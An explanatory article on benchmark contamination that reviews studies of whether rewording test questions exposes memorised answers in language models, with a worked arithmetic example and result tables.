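# Whether paraphrased test items measure generalisation or only robustness to wording

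## What is a paraphrased test item meant to show?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, much of it from the public internet. Developers and outside evaluators compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed tests with known answers. Many well-known benchmarks are also public, so their questions can end up in a model's training text, and a high score may then reflect exposure to the test more than skill. A common check is to reword the questions and run the test again. What this check can show depends on what the model stored during training, and researchers use the relevant terms in different ways.

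### Benchmark items, contamination and memorisation

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. A benchmark item is one question together with its answer key. Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "test item" in nearly the same sense, to mean an individual question or problem in an evaluation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that benchmarks have driven progress in AI partly because the test set never changes, which makes results reproducible and puts every team through the same test. Keeping the test set fixed also means its questions have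 years to spread across the internet.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. Researchers disagree about how close an equivalent must be, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no unified definition in the field. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact contamination, where a test item appears unchanged in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with different punctuation, synonyms or sentence structure. They count transformed copies as contamination, but report a continuing debate over whether to do so, because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers such an item recalled the answer or worked it out. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) use a broader definition that includes translations and derivative discussions,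 such as a blog post that walks through the solution. The cases that matter most can usefully be called semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but whose solutions are enough to solve it.

A model has memorised an item if it answers from a stored link between that item and its answer, without solving the problem. Having the item in the training data (contamination) makes this possible but does not guarantee it. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) examined three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and classed only 909 to 982 of its 14,006 questions as memorised, depending on the model. It also disputes the common assumption that memorisation directly improves performance. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in language models, defines it roughly as "learning that involves only little generalization"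 and notes that nobody has drawn a clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation.

### Why evaluators reword items

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted runs of 13 words that appeared in both, but *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that such searches need full access to the training data and can miss rephrased copies. Developers of closed models do not give outsiders that access. Test makers can also keep the test secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has begun offering to evaluate volunteers' models in a sequestered environment, on data they have not seen. Secrecy can protect new tests, but not a benchmark that has been online since 2018.

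Rewording test items requires only the ability to put questions to the model, not access to its training data or a new test. It also serves a different purpose. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that real users express the same request in many ways, so an evaluator may want to know how a model handles varied wording whether or not it was trained on the test. They had a model write five paraphrases of nearly every question in their samples from six benchmarks, about 265,000 paraphrases in all, and tested 34 models on them. A paraphrase set is a group of rewordings of one item that are supposed to keep its meaning and answer. If developers can neither see the set nor train on it, it is a hidden holdout paraphrase set.

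Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used a simple version of the procedure. One model answers a multiple-choice science question. A model from a different family rewrites the question but leaves the answer options alone, and the first model answers again. The result is the gap

Δ = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the paraphrases.

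Δ was between 6 and 10 percentage points for two small models on about 600 questions. This gap directly measures surface-form robustness, or whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording of a question changes.

### The usual inference

Researchers often infer more than that from the gap. If accuracy falls on the rewordings, they usually conclude that the model had memorised the originals, and if accuracy holds, that the model generalises. Navarro Carranza writes that paraphrasing exposes whether a model has internalised the concepts or "simply memorized familiar strings". Reddy M and Karmakar put it more strictly: "A purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop." *LastingBench* (2025) states that a model with true comprehension should lose very little accuracy on rephrased questions, and treats a substantial loss as a sign of memorisation.

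The reasoning rests on two assumptions about how models work, either of which could be false. The first is that a model can recall a memorised answer only when the question has its original wording. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, makes this assumption explicit. It presents each example in 35 prompt variations, on the expectation that a model relying on memory would succeed on perhaps one of them and score 2.8% for that example. The second assumption, which authors state less often, is that a model able to solve a problem will solve it in any wording.

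### One problem at increasing distance from training

To see what each kind of change can detect, suppose a model's training data contain one school arithmetic problem with its answer, and nothing else like it. An evaluator then asks five questions, each less similar to that problem than the one before.

- Original: Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5. How many are left? (4 × 6 − 5 = 19)
- Paraphrase: After giving away 5 pens, how many does Ana still have, if she had bought 4 boxes with 6 pens in each? (19)
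- Symbolic variant: Ana buys 7 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 9. How many are left? (7 × 8 − 9 = 47)
- Hard perturbation: Ana has 31 pens left after she gave away 5, and each box held 6. How many boxes did she buy? ((31 + 5) ÷ 6 = 6)
- Unrelated problem: A family pays 35 euros at a museum for 3 adults at 9 euros each and some children at 4 euros each. How many children are there? ((35 − 27) ÷ 4 = 2)

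An evaluator makes a symbolic variant by turning an existing item into a template, filling in new names or numbers, and recomputing the answer. This is a simple perturbation, meaning that the original solution method still works. After a hard perturbation, that method no longer works. For example, multiplying boxes by pens and subtracting doesn't help if the question asks for the number of boxes. The museum problem has a different story and structure, but it requires the same skill of turning a few sentences into arithmetic.

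Four hypothetical solvers could each answer Ana's problem in a different way. The string matcher has stored the exact text of the problem with the answer 19, and answers only when it finds that text. The meaning matcher has stored 19 with the content of the problem, so any description of Ana's 4 boxes, 6 pens and 5 gifts retrieves it. The procedure replayer has stored a recipe rather than an answer: "boxes times pens per box, minus pens given away". It puts whatever numbers it finds into the three places. The problem solver works out from each text which quantity is wanted, then calculates it.

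| Solver | Original | Paraphrase | Symbolic variant | Hard perturbation | Unrelated problem | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matcher | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | Paraphrase |
| Meaning matcher | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | Symbolic variant |
| Procedure replayer | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | Hard perturbation |
| Problem solver | right | right | right | right | right | None |

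Only the string matcher fails the paraphrase. The meaning matcher gets a perfect score on it although it cannot multiply, and fails only when the numbers change, for instance by answering 19 where the answer is 47. The procedure replayer can handle new numbers too, but the hard perturbation doesn't give it the number of boxes, and if it uses the 31 instead, it gets 31 × 6 − 5 = 181. An evaluator who had run only the paraphrase would have concluded that three very different solvers all generalise.

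A real model probably mixes these methods. It may retrieve some answers, replay recipes for others and solve the rest, and its benchmark score averages over all three. The rows of the table are therefore better read as ways of answering a single item than as types of model.

### Generalisation over what distance?

In a sense the evaluator would have been right each time, because the meaning matcher generalises from one wording to another and the procedure replayer generalises from one set of numbers to another. Generalisation means solving items whose solutions the training data did not already supply, and it is always relative to some kind of difference from training. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and found no real agreement on which kind of generalisation matters. They write that for decades researchers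 commonly required only that training and test data be different, and met this requirement by splitting one collection at random. They classify generalisation into six types, including generalisation across tasks, languages and domains, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. A claim that a model "generalises" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies whether the test items differed from the training data in wording, numbers, method or the whole problem.

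The distance also depends on the model's training data, not just on the two texts that the evaluator compares. The ladder above assumed that the training data included only the original. If they had also included the museum problem, the string matcher would have passed it, however different it looks from the problem about Ana's pens. Chollet argues that unlimited training data let developers "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task, which hides how well a system generalises. A model with enough stored solution methods would pass many hard perturbations in this way. Evaluators who do not know the training data can judge how far a new item is from the original, but not how far it is from everything the model was trained on.

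NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimating generalized accuracy from a benchmark makes sense if its questions represent that wider universe. Contamination undermines the estimate because the model may have been trained on the benchmark questions but not on the others. Paraphrases do little to fix this, since they reword the same problems without adding new ones. Training on part of a benchmark can even raise scores on its unseen items without any gain on related tests, an effect known as shallow generalisation.

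### How each half of the inference can fail

A model that never saw an item can still lose accuracy when the wording changes. Suppose a fifth solver learned from other exercises to multiply the first two numbers in a problem and subtract the third. It has never seen the problem about Ana, yet it answers the original correctly. The paraphrase mentions the 5 before the 4 and the 6, so this solver computes 5 × 4 − 6 and answers 14. Its accuracy falls because its method is crude, not because it had memorised the answer. Something similar may happen in practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 recent models, reports that AI agents often cope well with technical faults but can fail when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers treat this as a problem of reliability and do not attribute it to memorisation.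 Accuracy can also fall because the rewording has changed the correct answer.

Scores can also rise when questions are paraphrased. In the experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, GPT-4o answered 58.8% of the original questions correctly and 67.7% of the paraphrases. The usual inference, from a fall in score to memorisation, does not cover this result. The experiment used only 100 questions and GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, so the rise is weak evidence about the model, as an equally large fall would have been. In general, a fall is evidence of memorisation only to the extent that falls are more common among models that memorised the items than among models that did not, and a paraphrase test alone does not measure how common they are among models that did not.

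Passing a paraphrased item does not show generalisation if a model that memorised the original can also pass. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that solved a problem as originally worded, solved it again when rephrased, and then produced the right answer with a full chain of reasoning from only a handful of keywords. This single case is at most suggestive of memorisation, since the keywords may have been enough to reconstruct the question.

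*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) offers firmer evidence from a controlled experiment. Singh built 2,048 programming tasks, each with four candidate values. An arbitrary private link between a key and a value determined which candidate was correct. A solver cannot derive this link from the task, so a model that has not been given it can only guess, with 25% accuracy. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the links for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on the same task. Any advantage for the version given that task's link has to come from memory. Across two models and two programming domains, this advantage averaged 6.33 percentage points in the original wording and 6.28 points after a paraphrase. It was still 4.05 points after a deeper change to the database layout or programming interface.

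The paraphrase removed almost none of the gain from memorisation. The design does favour memory, because training repeated each record 32 times and all versions of a task share the link from key to answer. Ordinary benchmark items have no such key, but they do have names, numbers and answer options. Navarro Carranza's procedure, like many others, requires the paraphraser to keep the names and numbers unchanged and does not alter the options.

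## Does rewording a question stop a model from using a memorised answer?

Singh's tasks were artificial, but other researchers have run comparable tests on ordinary questions about trivia, school science and arithmetic. These tests are most informative when the researchers know whether the training data contained a question or a rewording of it. Otherwise, the results are hard to interpret. For example, 28 of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested on MMLU did worse on paraphrases, but nobody knows which of the original questions those models had memorised.

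### Reworded questions in older training sets

The problem predates today's chatbots. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) studied three collections of factual questions: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, drawn from search engines, and TriviaQA, drawn from trivia websites. The makers of each collection had divided its questions at random into a training set and a test set, and no question appeared word for word in both.

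Some test questions are reworded training questions. Lewis and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three question-answering test sets and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with a similar answer for each. The annotators found a training question that was a paraphrase with the same answer for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 of these pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, as with "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

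Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on three groups of test questions. The figures below are percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

| System | Paraphrase of the question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup program | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

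BART and the much larger T5-11B are language models that answer without looking up any documents. BART answered two thirds of the reworded questions correctly, but almost none of the questions whose answers weren't in its training set. FID first retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and uses them to answer, which probably explains why it does best on new questions.

The lookup program in the last row finds the training question closest in meaning to the test question and returns the answer stored with it. It cannot compose an answer, yet it scored slightly higher than BART on the reworded questions and on the test as a whole (26.7% against 26.5% on the whole test). The program is a working version of the meaning matcher from the example about Ana's pens, and it shows that a system can answer most reworded questions by retrieval alone.

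The three groups of questions may differ in difficulty, so the table does not isolate the effect of memorisation. Lewis and colleagues note that frequent answers, such as countries and public figures, should be rarer in the last group. Part of the fall from left to right may therefore reflect harder questions.

Two years earlier, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, described a related weakness in tests of systems that translate English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Many English questions correspond to the same query. Their dataset, Advising, contains 4,570 questions about university courses but only 211 distinct queries, once placeholders replace names and numbers. Researchers usually divided such data by question, so a test question counted as new if its wording was new, even if the training set contained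 the same query with different names. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed dividing the data by query instead, so that all questions with the same query go into the same part.

To show how much this matters, they built a system that can only pick a query template from the training set and fill the gaps with words from the question, so it can never write a query of a new form. It scored 80% on Advising, 57% on a set of questions about US geography and 95% on a set about restaurants when they divided the data by question, but 0% on all three when they divided it by query. A neural network that could generate new queries and copy words from the question fell from 70% to 0% on Advising and from 71% to 20% on the geography questions.

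The template system corresponds to the procedure replayer in the earlier example, and a test set of only reworded questions cannot reveal the system's limits. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues do not dismiss such tests, because if a dataset covers everything users will ask, its designers need to measure robustness to wording. Researchers still use both ways of dividing the data, and *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) adopts a stricter version that also masks table and column names, so queries with the same structure cannot appear in both parts.

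### Training on rewordings and testing on the originals

These older systems learned from small, specialised datasets. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose language models more directly. They used a strong language model to reword the items of a benchmark, trained Llama 2 or its programming variant CodeLlama on the reworded items and their answers, then gave the trained model the original test. The trained models had 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

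The experiment covered three benchmarks: MMLU, the school arithmetic test GSM8K, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. For MMLU, Yang and colleagues changed either the question alone or both the question and the answer options. They also translated the items into Chinese. For HumanEval, they changed the coding style and the names in the programs, or translated the programs into other languages such as C.

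The table gives accuracy on the original items before and after this training. Models trained on exact copies of the tests scored 100%, so the last column is the gain from reworded copies divided by the gain from exact copies: (after − before) ÷ (100 − before).

| Training text | 7B model, before and after | 13B model, before and after | Share of the exact-copy gain, 7B and 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
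| MMLU, question reworded | 45.3 → 88.5 | 54.8 → 89.9 | 79%, 78% |
| MMLU, question and options reworded | 45.3 → 82.0 | 54.8 → 85.9 | 67%, 69% |
| MMLU, question in Chinese | 45.3 → 91.1 | 54.8 → 93.7 | 84%, 86% |
| MMLU, question and options in Chinese | 45.3 → 74.3 | 54.8 → 80.9 | 53%, 58% |
| GSM8K, reworded | 14.6 → 86.7 | 28.7 → 95.3 | 84%, 93% |
| HumanEval, reworded in Python | 32.9 → 67.7 | 36.0 → 81.1 | 52%, 70% |
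| HumanEval, translated into C | 32.9 → 45.7 | 36.0 → 48.2 | 19%, 19% |

In every row except the last, the model kept at least half of the gain it would have had from exact copies. The 13B model scored 81.1% on HumanEval, well above the 67.0% that Yang and colleagues cite for GPT-4, then a far stronger model. Even translation into Chinese preserved most of the gain as long as the answer options stayed in English.

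The MMLU rows also suggest that models recognise an item partly by its options. When Yang and colleagues changed the options as well as the question, the gain shrank in both languages. Paraphrase tests that keep the original options, such as Navarro Carranza's, therefore leave a model one of the cues it could use to retrieve a memorised answer.

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. On MMLU, training went through the reworded test 16 times, probably far more than it would go through an accidental copy on a web page. On MMLU and GSM8K, the untrained models were given five worked examples before each question and the trained models were given none, so the before and after scores come from slightly different conditions. Yang and colleagues also reworded every item in each test, which left no untouched items for comparison. Some of the gain may come from learning the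 style of the benchmark, as in shallow generalisation. But the 13B model, which is small, gained 67 points on arithmetic problems, so it has probably stored a good deal about the individual items.

### Why text filters miss reworded copies

Developers often try to remove test items from training data with an n-gram filter, which looks for an identical run of n words in both texts. Rewording can get a test item past this filter. For example, "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5" and its paraphrase share no run longer than two words, so a filter set to ten words would not match them. Long numbers and technical names can create longer matches, and Yang and colleagues varied the format of those too.

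One study tested filters on pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects, half of them rewordings and half random pairs. A filter that looks for matching ten-word sequences found none of the rewordings, in English or Chinese, although it was good at finding exact copies. A filter based on similarity of meaning worked better but needed a different threshold for each subject. A threshold of 0.8 might suit abstract algebra, but it would miss rewordings in sociology, and lowering it to 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

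Yang and colleagues therefore used the similarity search only to draw up a shortlist, then asked GPT-4 to judge whether each shortlisted text was a rewording of the test item. They found rewordings of 8.5% of HumanEval's problems in a sample of RedPajama and 18.9% in a sample of The Stack, both public training sets. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote, contained rewordings of 12.8%. These percentages depend on GPT-4's judgement of what counts as the same problem.

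Reworded duplicates can arise without anyone cheating. In MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4 matched 79 test items to problems in the collection's own training set. One test item asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. A developer could remove every exact copy of a benchmark's items from the training data and still train on the answers to some of them.

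### Training on the originals and testing on rewordings

An evaluator with a hidden set of paraphrased items faces the reverse of Yang and colleagues' experiment. The model may have trained on the original items, and the evaluator hopes that new wording will stop it from using them. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained very small models directly on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a suite of ten benchmarks. After training on the MMLU test set, a model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, higher than any model on the leaderboard at the time, but less than 3% on the nine other benchmarks. In a January 2026 version of the paper, they report that paraphrasing the test only partly reduces such inflated scores.

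A partial reduction is difficult to interpret on its own. If a contaminated model drops from 90% to 70% on paraphrases, the paraphrases may have removed all the benefit of memorisation or very little of it, depending on how the model would have scored if it had never trained on the test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, designed their study around this missing comparison. They define three scenarios:

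- Clean: an uncontaminated model takes the original benchmark.
- Contaminated: the same model takes the original benchmark after training on it.
- Mitigated: the contaminated model takes an updated benchmark, for example a paraphrased one.

Earlier studies usually counted an update as successful if accuracy fell from the contaminated to the mitigated scenario, or if it returned to the clean level. Sun and colleagues object that a fall has no clear meaning without the clean score, and that a model can get the same average by answering different questions correctly. On a five-question test, a model might get only questions 1 and 2 right in the clean scenario and only questions 4 and 5 right in the mitigated one. Its accuracy would be 40% both times, but the updated test would not be measuring the same thing.

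They therefore compare results question by question. Let M be the clean model and M* the same model after training on the benchmark, and let D be the original benchmark and D′ the updated one. R(M, D) is the list of right and wrong results when M takes D, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. The two criteria are:

Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

Resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M*, D′))

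Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right before and after the update. Resistance is high if training on the original benchmark does not change which updated questions the model gets right. A good update needs both. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance. Replacing an arithmetic test with a history test may give high resistance, but the new test no longer measures arithmetic.

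An invented example with five paraphrased questions shows how the criteria can contradict a simple comparison of scores.

| Model and test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, originals | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Clean, paraphrases | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Contaminated, originals | right | right | right | right | right |
| Contaminated, paraphrases | right | right | right | right | wrong |

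The clean model's results on the originals and the paraphrases agree on four of the five questions, so fidelity is 0.8. On the paraphrases, the clean and contaminated models agree only on Q1 and Q5, so resistance is 0.4. The contaminated model still scores 80% on the paraphrases, while the clean model scores 20%, so most of the inflation survives. An evaluator without the clean model would see only the contaminated model's accuracy fall from 100% to 80%, and might wrongly conclude that the paraphrases had exposed the memorisation.

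Sun and colleagues applied these criteria to ten models with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters. They started with 14 candidates and kept those for which all three detection methods detected no contamination on any benchmark. The five benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, the science test ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, and RepliQA. RepliQA is a set of questions about invented people and places that appeared in December 2024, too late for any of the models to have trained on it.

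The researchers contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild version, they trained it once on a mixture of the benchmark and 20,000 unrelated examples, to imitate accidental contamination. In the intensive version, they trained it three times on the benchmark alone, to imitate a developer who cheats. In the great majority of cases, the training had the intended effect, since accuracy on the original items rose substantially while general language ability remained stable.

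The study compared 20 ways of updating a benchmark. Sixteen were meant to preserve the questions' meaning. They included synonyms, new sentence structure, typing errors, added context, translation into Chinese or French, translation into another language and back, rewording or reordering the answer options, and combinations of these. The other four used a language model to write new questions based on the old ones. No strategy achieved significantly higher resistance than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks, and none did well on both fidelity and resistance.

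This is the broadest evidence that paraphrasing does not reliably block memorised answers, though some strategies may still have helped on some benchmarks. Any difference between the clean and contaminated models also lowers resistance, whatever its cause. If training on the benchmark taught a model the format or improved its arithmetic, the model would answer more of the updated questions correctly, and resistance would fall even if it recalled no particular item. This matters most for the four strategies that write new questions, where a gain may have nothing to do with a stored answer.

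Singh's experiment isolates memory better, though it uses artificial tasks. Paraphrasing removed almost none of the advantage there either. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive.

### Memory for exact wording

Other experiments suggest that language models do store wording very precisely. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, used a method from the psychology of human memory. He trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts that were not in their earlier training data. He then paired each sentence with a paraphrase and counted it as recognised if the model assigned it a higher probability than the paraphrase.

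After one exposure, almost all of the models recognised the studied sentences with very high accuracy, and after two or three their accuracy was near-perfect. This was true even when the alternative differed by only one synonym, such as "duty" instead of "obligation". A model that had stored only the gist of each sentence could not have done this. But because the test compares two sentences, a model could pass it even if training had also made the paraphrase more predictable, by a smaller amount.

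In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much near-copies of a text add to a model's memory of it. They wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and inserted each passage ten times into a book. In some trials, the ten copies were identical. In others, one copy was intact and the other nine each had some tokens replaced with others that could fit the context. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one pass, then measured how well its predictions distinguished the intact passages from similar passages it had never trained on, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

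Ten identical copies gave 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Replacing four tokens in each near-copy gave 0.87, so the altered passages helped almost as much as exact ones. Replacing 32 tokens, about a third of the passage, gave 0.68, so most of the benefit of repetition was lost. A later version of the paper estimates that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy, and concludes that this kind of memorisation depends mainly on shared word sequences and much less on shared meaning.

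If that applied to every kind of memorisation, a thorough paraphrase should work well, because it keeps the meaning and breaks up the word sequences. The results of Yang and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues appear to conflict with this, but their benchmark experiments measured whether the model gives the correct answer. The experiments by Orhan and by Shilov and colleagues mostly measured how predictable a text is to the model.

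The problem about Ana's pens shows how both could be true. If a model has trained on the original problem several times, the exact sentence "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pens" may be far more predictable to it than the paraphrase. But the model only has to produce "19" after reading the question, and "19" may be the most likely answer to both versions. The paraphrase also keeps some of the original wording, including the name, the numbers and words such as "boxes". If overlapping fragments are enough to strengthen a memory during training, they may also be enough to trigger it during a test, although neither Orhan nor Shilov and colleagues tested this.

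### Size, exposure and task

Paraphrasing may be less effective at stopping larger models from using memorised answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, rewording preserved 84% of the exact-copy gain on GSM8K for the 7B model and 93% for the 13B model. On HumanEval in Python, the figures were 52% and 70%, but on MMLU the two models differed little. Lewis and colleagues found that T5-11B did better than BART on test questions with a paraphrase in training, and suggested that a larger model can store more questions and recognise them better. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because the first comparison covers only two sizes and the second is between models that also differ in other ways. The largest models in use today are also far larger than the largest that Sun and colleagues tested, which had 34 billion parameters.

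The number of exposures probably matters more. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that models must see a sequence many times before they can reproduce it word for word, and that better-trained models memorise more. Orhan found that models could recognise a sentence after one exposure but not reliably recall it. Given the first half of a sentence they had studied, most models needed three exposures to complete it almost perfectly. The results from Yang and colleagues' 16 passes through MMLU and Singh's 32 repetitions therefore apply best to benchmarks that a developer trained on deliberately or that appear many times on the internet. Sun and colleagues' mild contamination, which used a single pass, is closer to accidental contamination.

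Even that single pass was a generous test of memory, because it came at the end of training. After one model had learned the blog sentences, Orhan continued to train it on news articles. Its ability to complete the sentences dropped sharply within the first ten updates and then declined more slowly, although it could still complete some of them almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. It retained its ability to recognise the sentences much better. A model that met a benchmark item once, early in a long training run, may therefore be unable to recall the answer even when the item keeps its original wording. If accuracy on such an item falls after a rewording, memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

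A paraphrase usually leaves the answer unchanged, so for multiple-choice questions and short factual or numerical answers, the model can give exactly the response it stored. Programming is partly different, because a solution stored in one language is not a correct response in another. When Yang and colleagues trained models on HumanEval solutions in C and tested them in Python, the gain was only 19% of the gain from training on exact copies. Training on five programming languages together raised the share to 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 13B model, perhaps because the models learned which parts of a solution stay the same across languages.

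## What does a fall in accuracy on paraphrased questions show?

Singh and Sun and colleagues could control what their models had memorised because they did some of the training themselves. Most researchers who reword a benchmark use it to test finished models whose training data they have not seen. These models usually score a few points lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, and memorisation is only one possible cause.

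### How far scores fall

Navarro Carranza tested two models with 7 billion parameters on school science questions from ARC. When the questions were paraphrased, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on 300 questions from ARC's easier set and from 89% to 83% on 299 from its harder set. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%. Each model answered questions paraphrased by the other, so Mistral's larger fall on the easier questions may reflect Qwen's paraphrasing as much as any weakness in Mistral.

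In a much larger study, Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 versions of each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, choosing each question's wording at random from the original and five paraphrases. They counted a model as worse on paraphrases if its score on the original test was above the middle half of its 1,000 scores, better if it was below, and unaffected if it was within. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, 5 were unaffected and 1 did better.

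This method detects very small changes. On a test with thousands of questions, the 1,000 scores lie close together, so a fall of a point or less may be enough to count a model as worse. Chance would also put some models outside the middle half, but about equally often on each side. A split of 28 to 1 therefore suggests that the original wording was easier for most models, though it does not show by how much. Six of the 34 models averaged 24% across the benchmarks, about what guessing among four options would give. Their scores could hardly fall, so they may account for some of the five models that were unaffected.

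The ranking of the models barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

On every benchmark τ was above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. That is reassuring for anyone who uses a benchmark only to compare models. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a fall of a few points cannot reorder models that are far apart. The result is less informative about models with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard.

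Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used four benchmarks on which models write their own answers, which can vary more than answers to multiple-choice questions. SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. They took between 152 and 1,129 questions from each benchmark and tested 13 models, from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, about eight per question on GSM8K, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning.

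Average accuracy across the different wordings was mostly within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original questions. The largest change was a fall of 7.3 points, for a small Qwen3 model on MATH-500. All 13 models did worse on GSM8K, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, but five of them did slightly better on TruthfulQA.

### The case for memorisation

Researchers usually read such falls as signs of memorisation, and Reddy M and Karmakar call them the "behavioral signature" of memorisation. Navarro Carranza is more cautious. He suggests memorisation as one possible explanation and a more general reliance on surface patterns as another, and notes that he did not check whether the questions were in either model's training data.

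If memorisation causes the falls in accuracy, they should be more common on benchmarks that have been public for longer. Lunardi and colleagues found a weak version of this pattern. More models tended to do worse on the paraphrases of older benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.33 between a benchmark's release date and the number of such models. They conjecture that models have overfitted to the older tests and that paraphrasing disrupts this effect.

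The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is based on only six benchmarks and is not statistically significant, which would normally require a correlation of about 0.8 with so few points. The benchmarks also differ in more than age. The oldest, RACE, consists of reading comprehension exams, and Lunardi and colleagues suggest that its questions may be more complex and ambiguous than others. Even the newest, MMLU, dates from September 2020, years before most of the models were released, and it is the benchmark on which 28 of the 34 models did worse. A better test of the conjecture would include benchmarks released after the models.

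### Answers change in both directions

A memorised answer can explain why a model gets the original right and the paraphrase wrong. It cannot explain the reverse, and the reverse is common. Faghih and colleagues measured how individual answers changed as well as how average scores did. Their main measures are:

- Mismatch rate: the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrase set.
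- Conflict rate, which they call non-determinism: the share of paraphrase sets in which the model gets at least two different results.
- Strict accuracy: the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording.
- Best-case accuracy: the share that it answers correctly in at least one wording.

The mismatch rate reached 23% and the conflict rate 47%, even though average accuracy had changed so little. The models always gave their most probable output, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

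A mismatch rate of 23% means different things on different benchmarks. On MATH-500, where each answer is either right or wrong, a small Qwen3 model switched between right and wrong on 23% of the questions. The two factual benchmarks have a third result, "not attempted", and a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a mismatch. Another small Qwen3 model had a mismatch rate of 23% on TruthfulQA, but only about half of those mismatches involved a correct answer.

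The table below gives four examples. The counts follow from the percentages that Faghih and colleagues report, and "wrong" includes questions the model did not attempt. For each question, the table compares the result for the original wording with the most common result across the set.

| Model and benchmark | Right on the original | Of these, turned wrong | Wrong on the original | Of these, turned right |
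|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 912 | 17 (1.9%) | 58 | 13 (22.4%) |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 749 | 52 (6.9%) | 180 | 66 (36.7%) |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 76 | 18 (23.7%) | 53 | 12 (22.6%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 65 | 22 (33.8%) | 320 | 22 (6.9%) |

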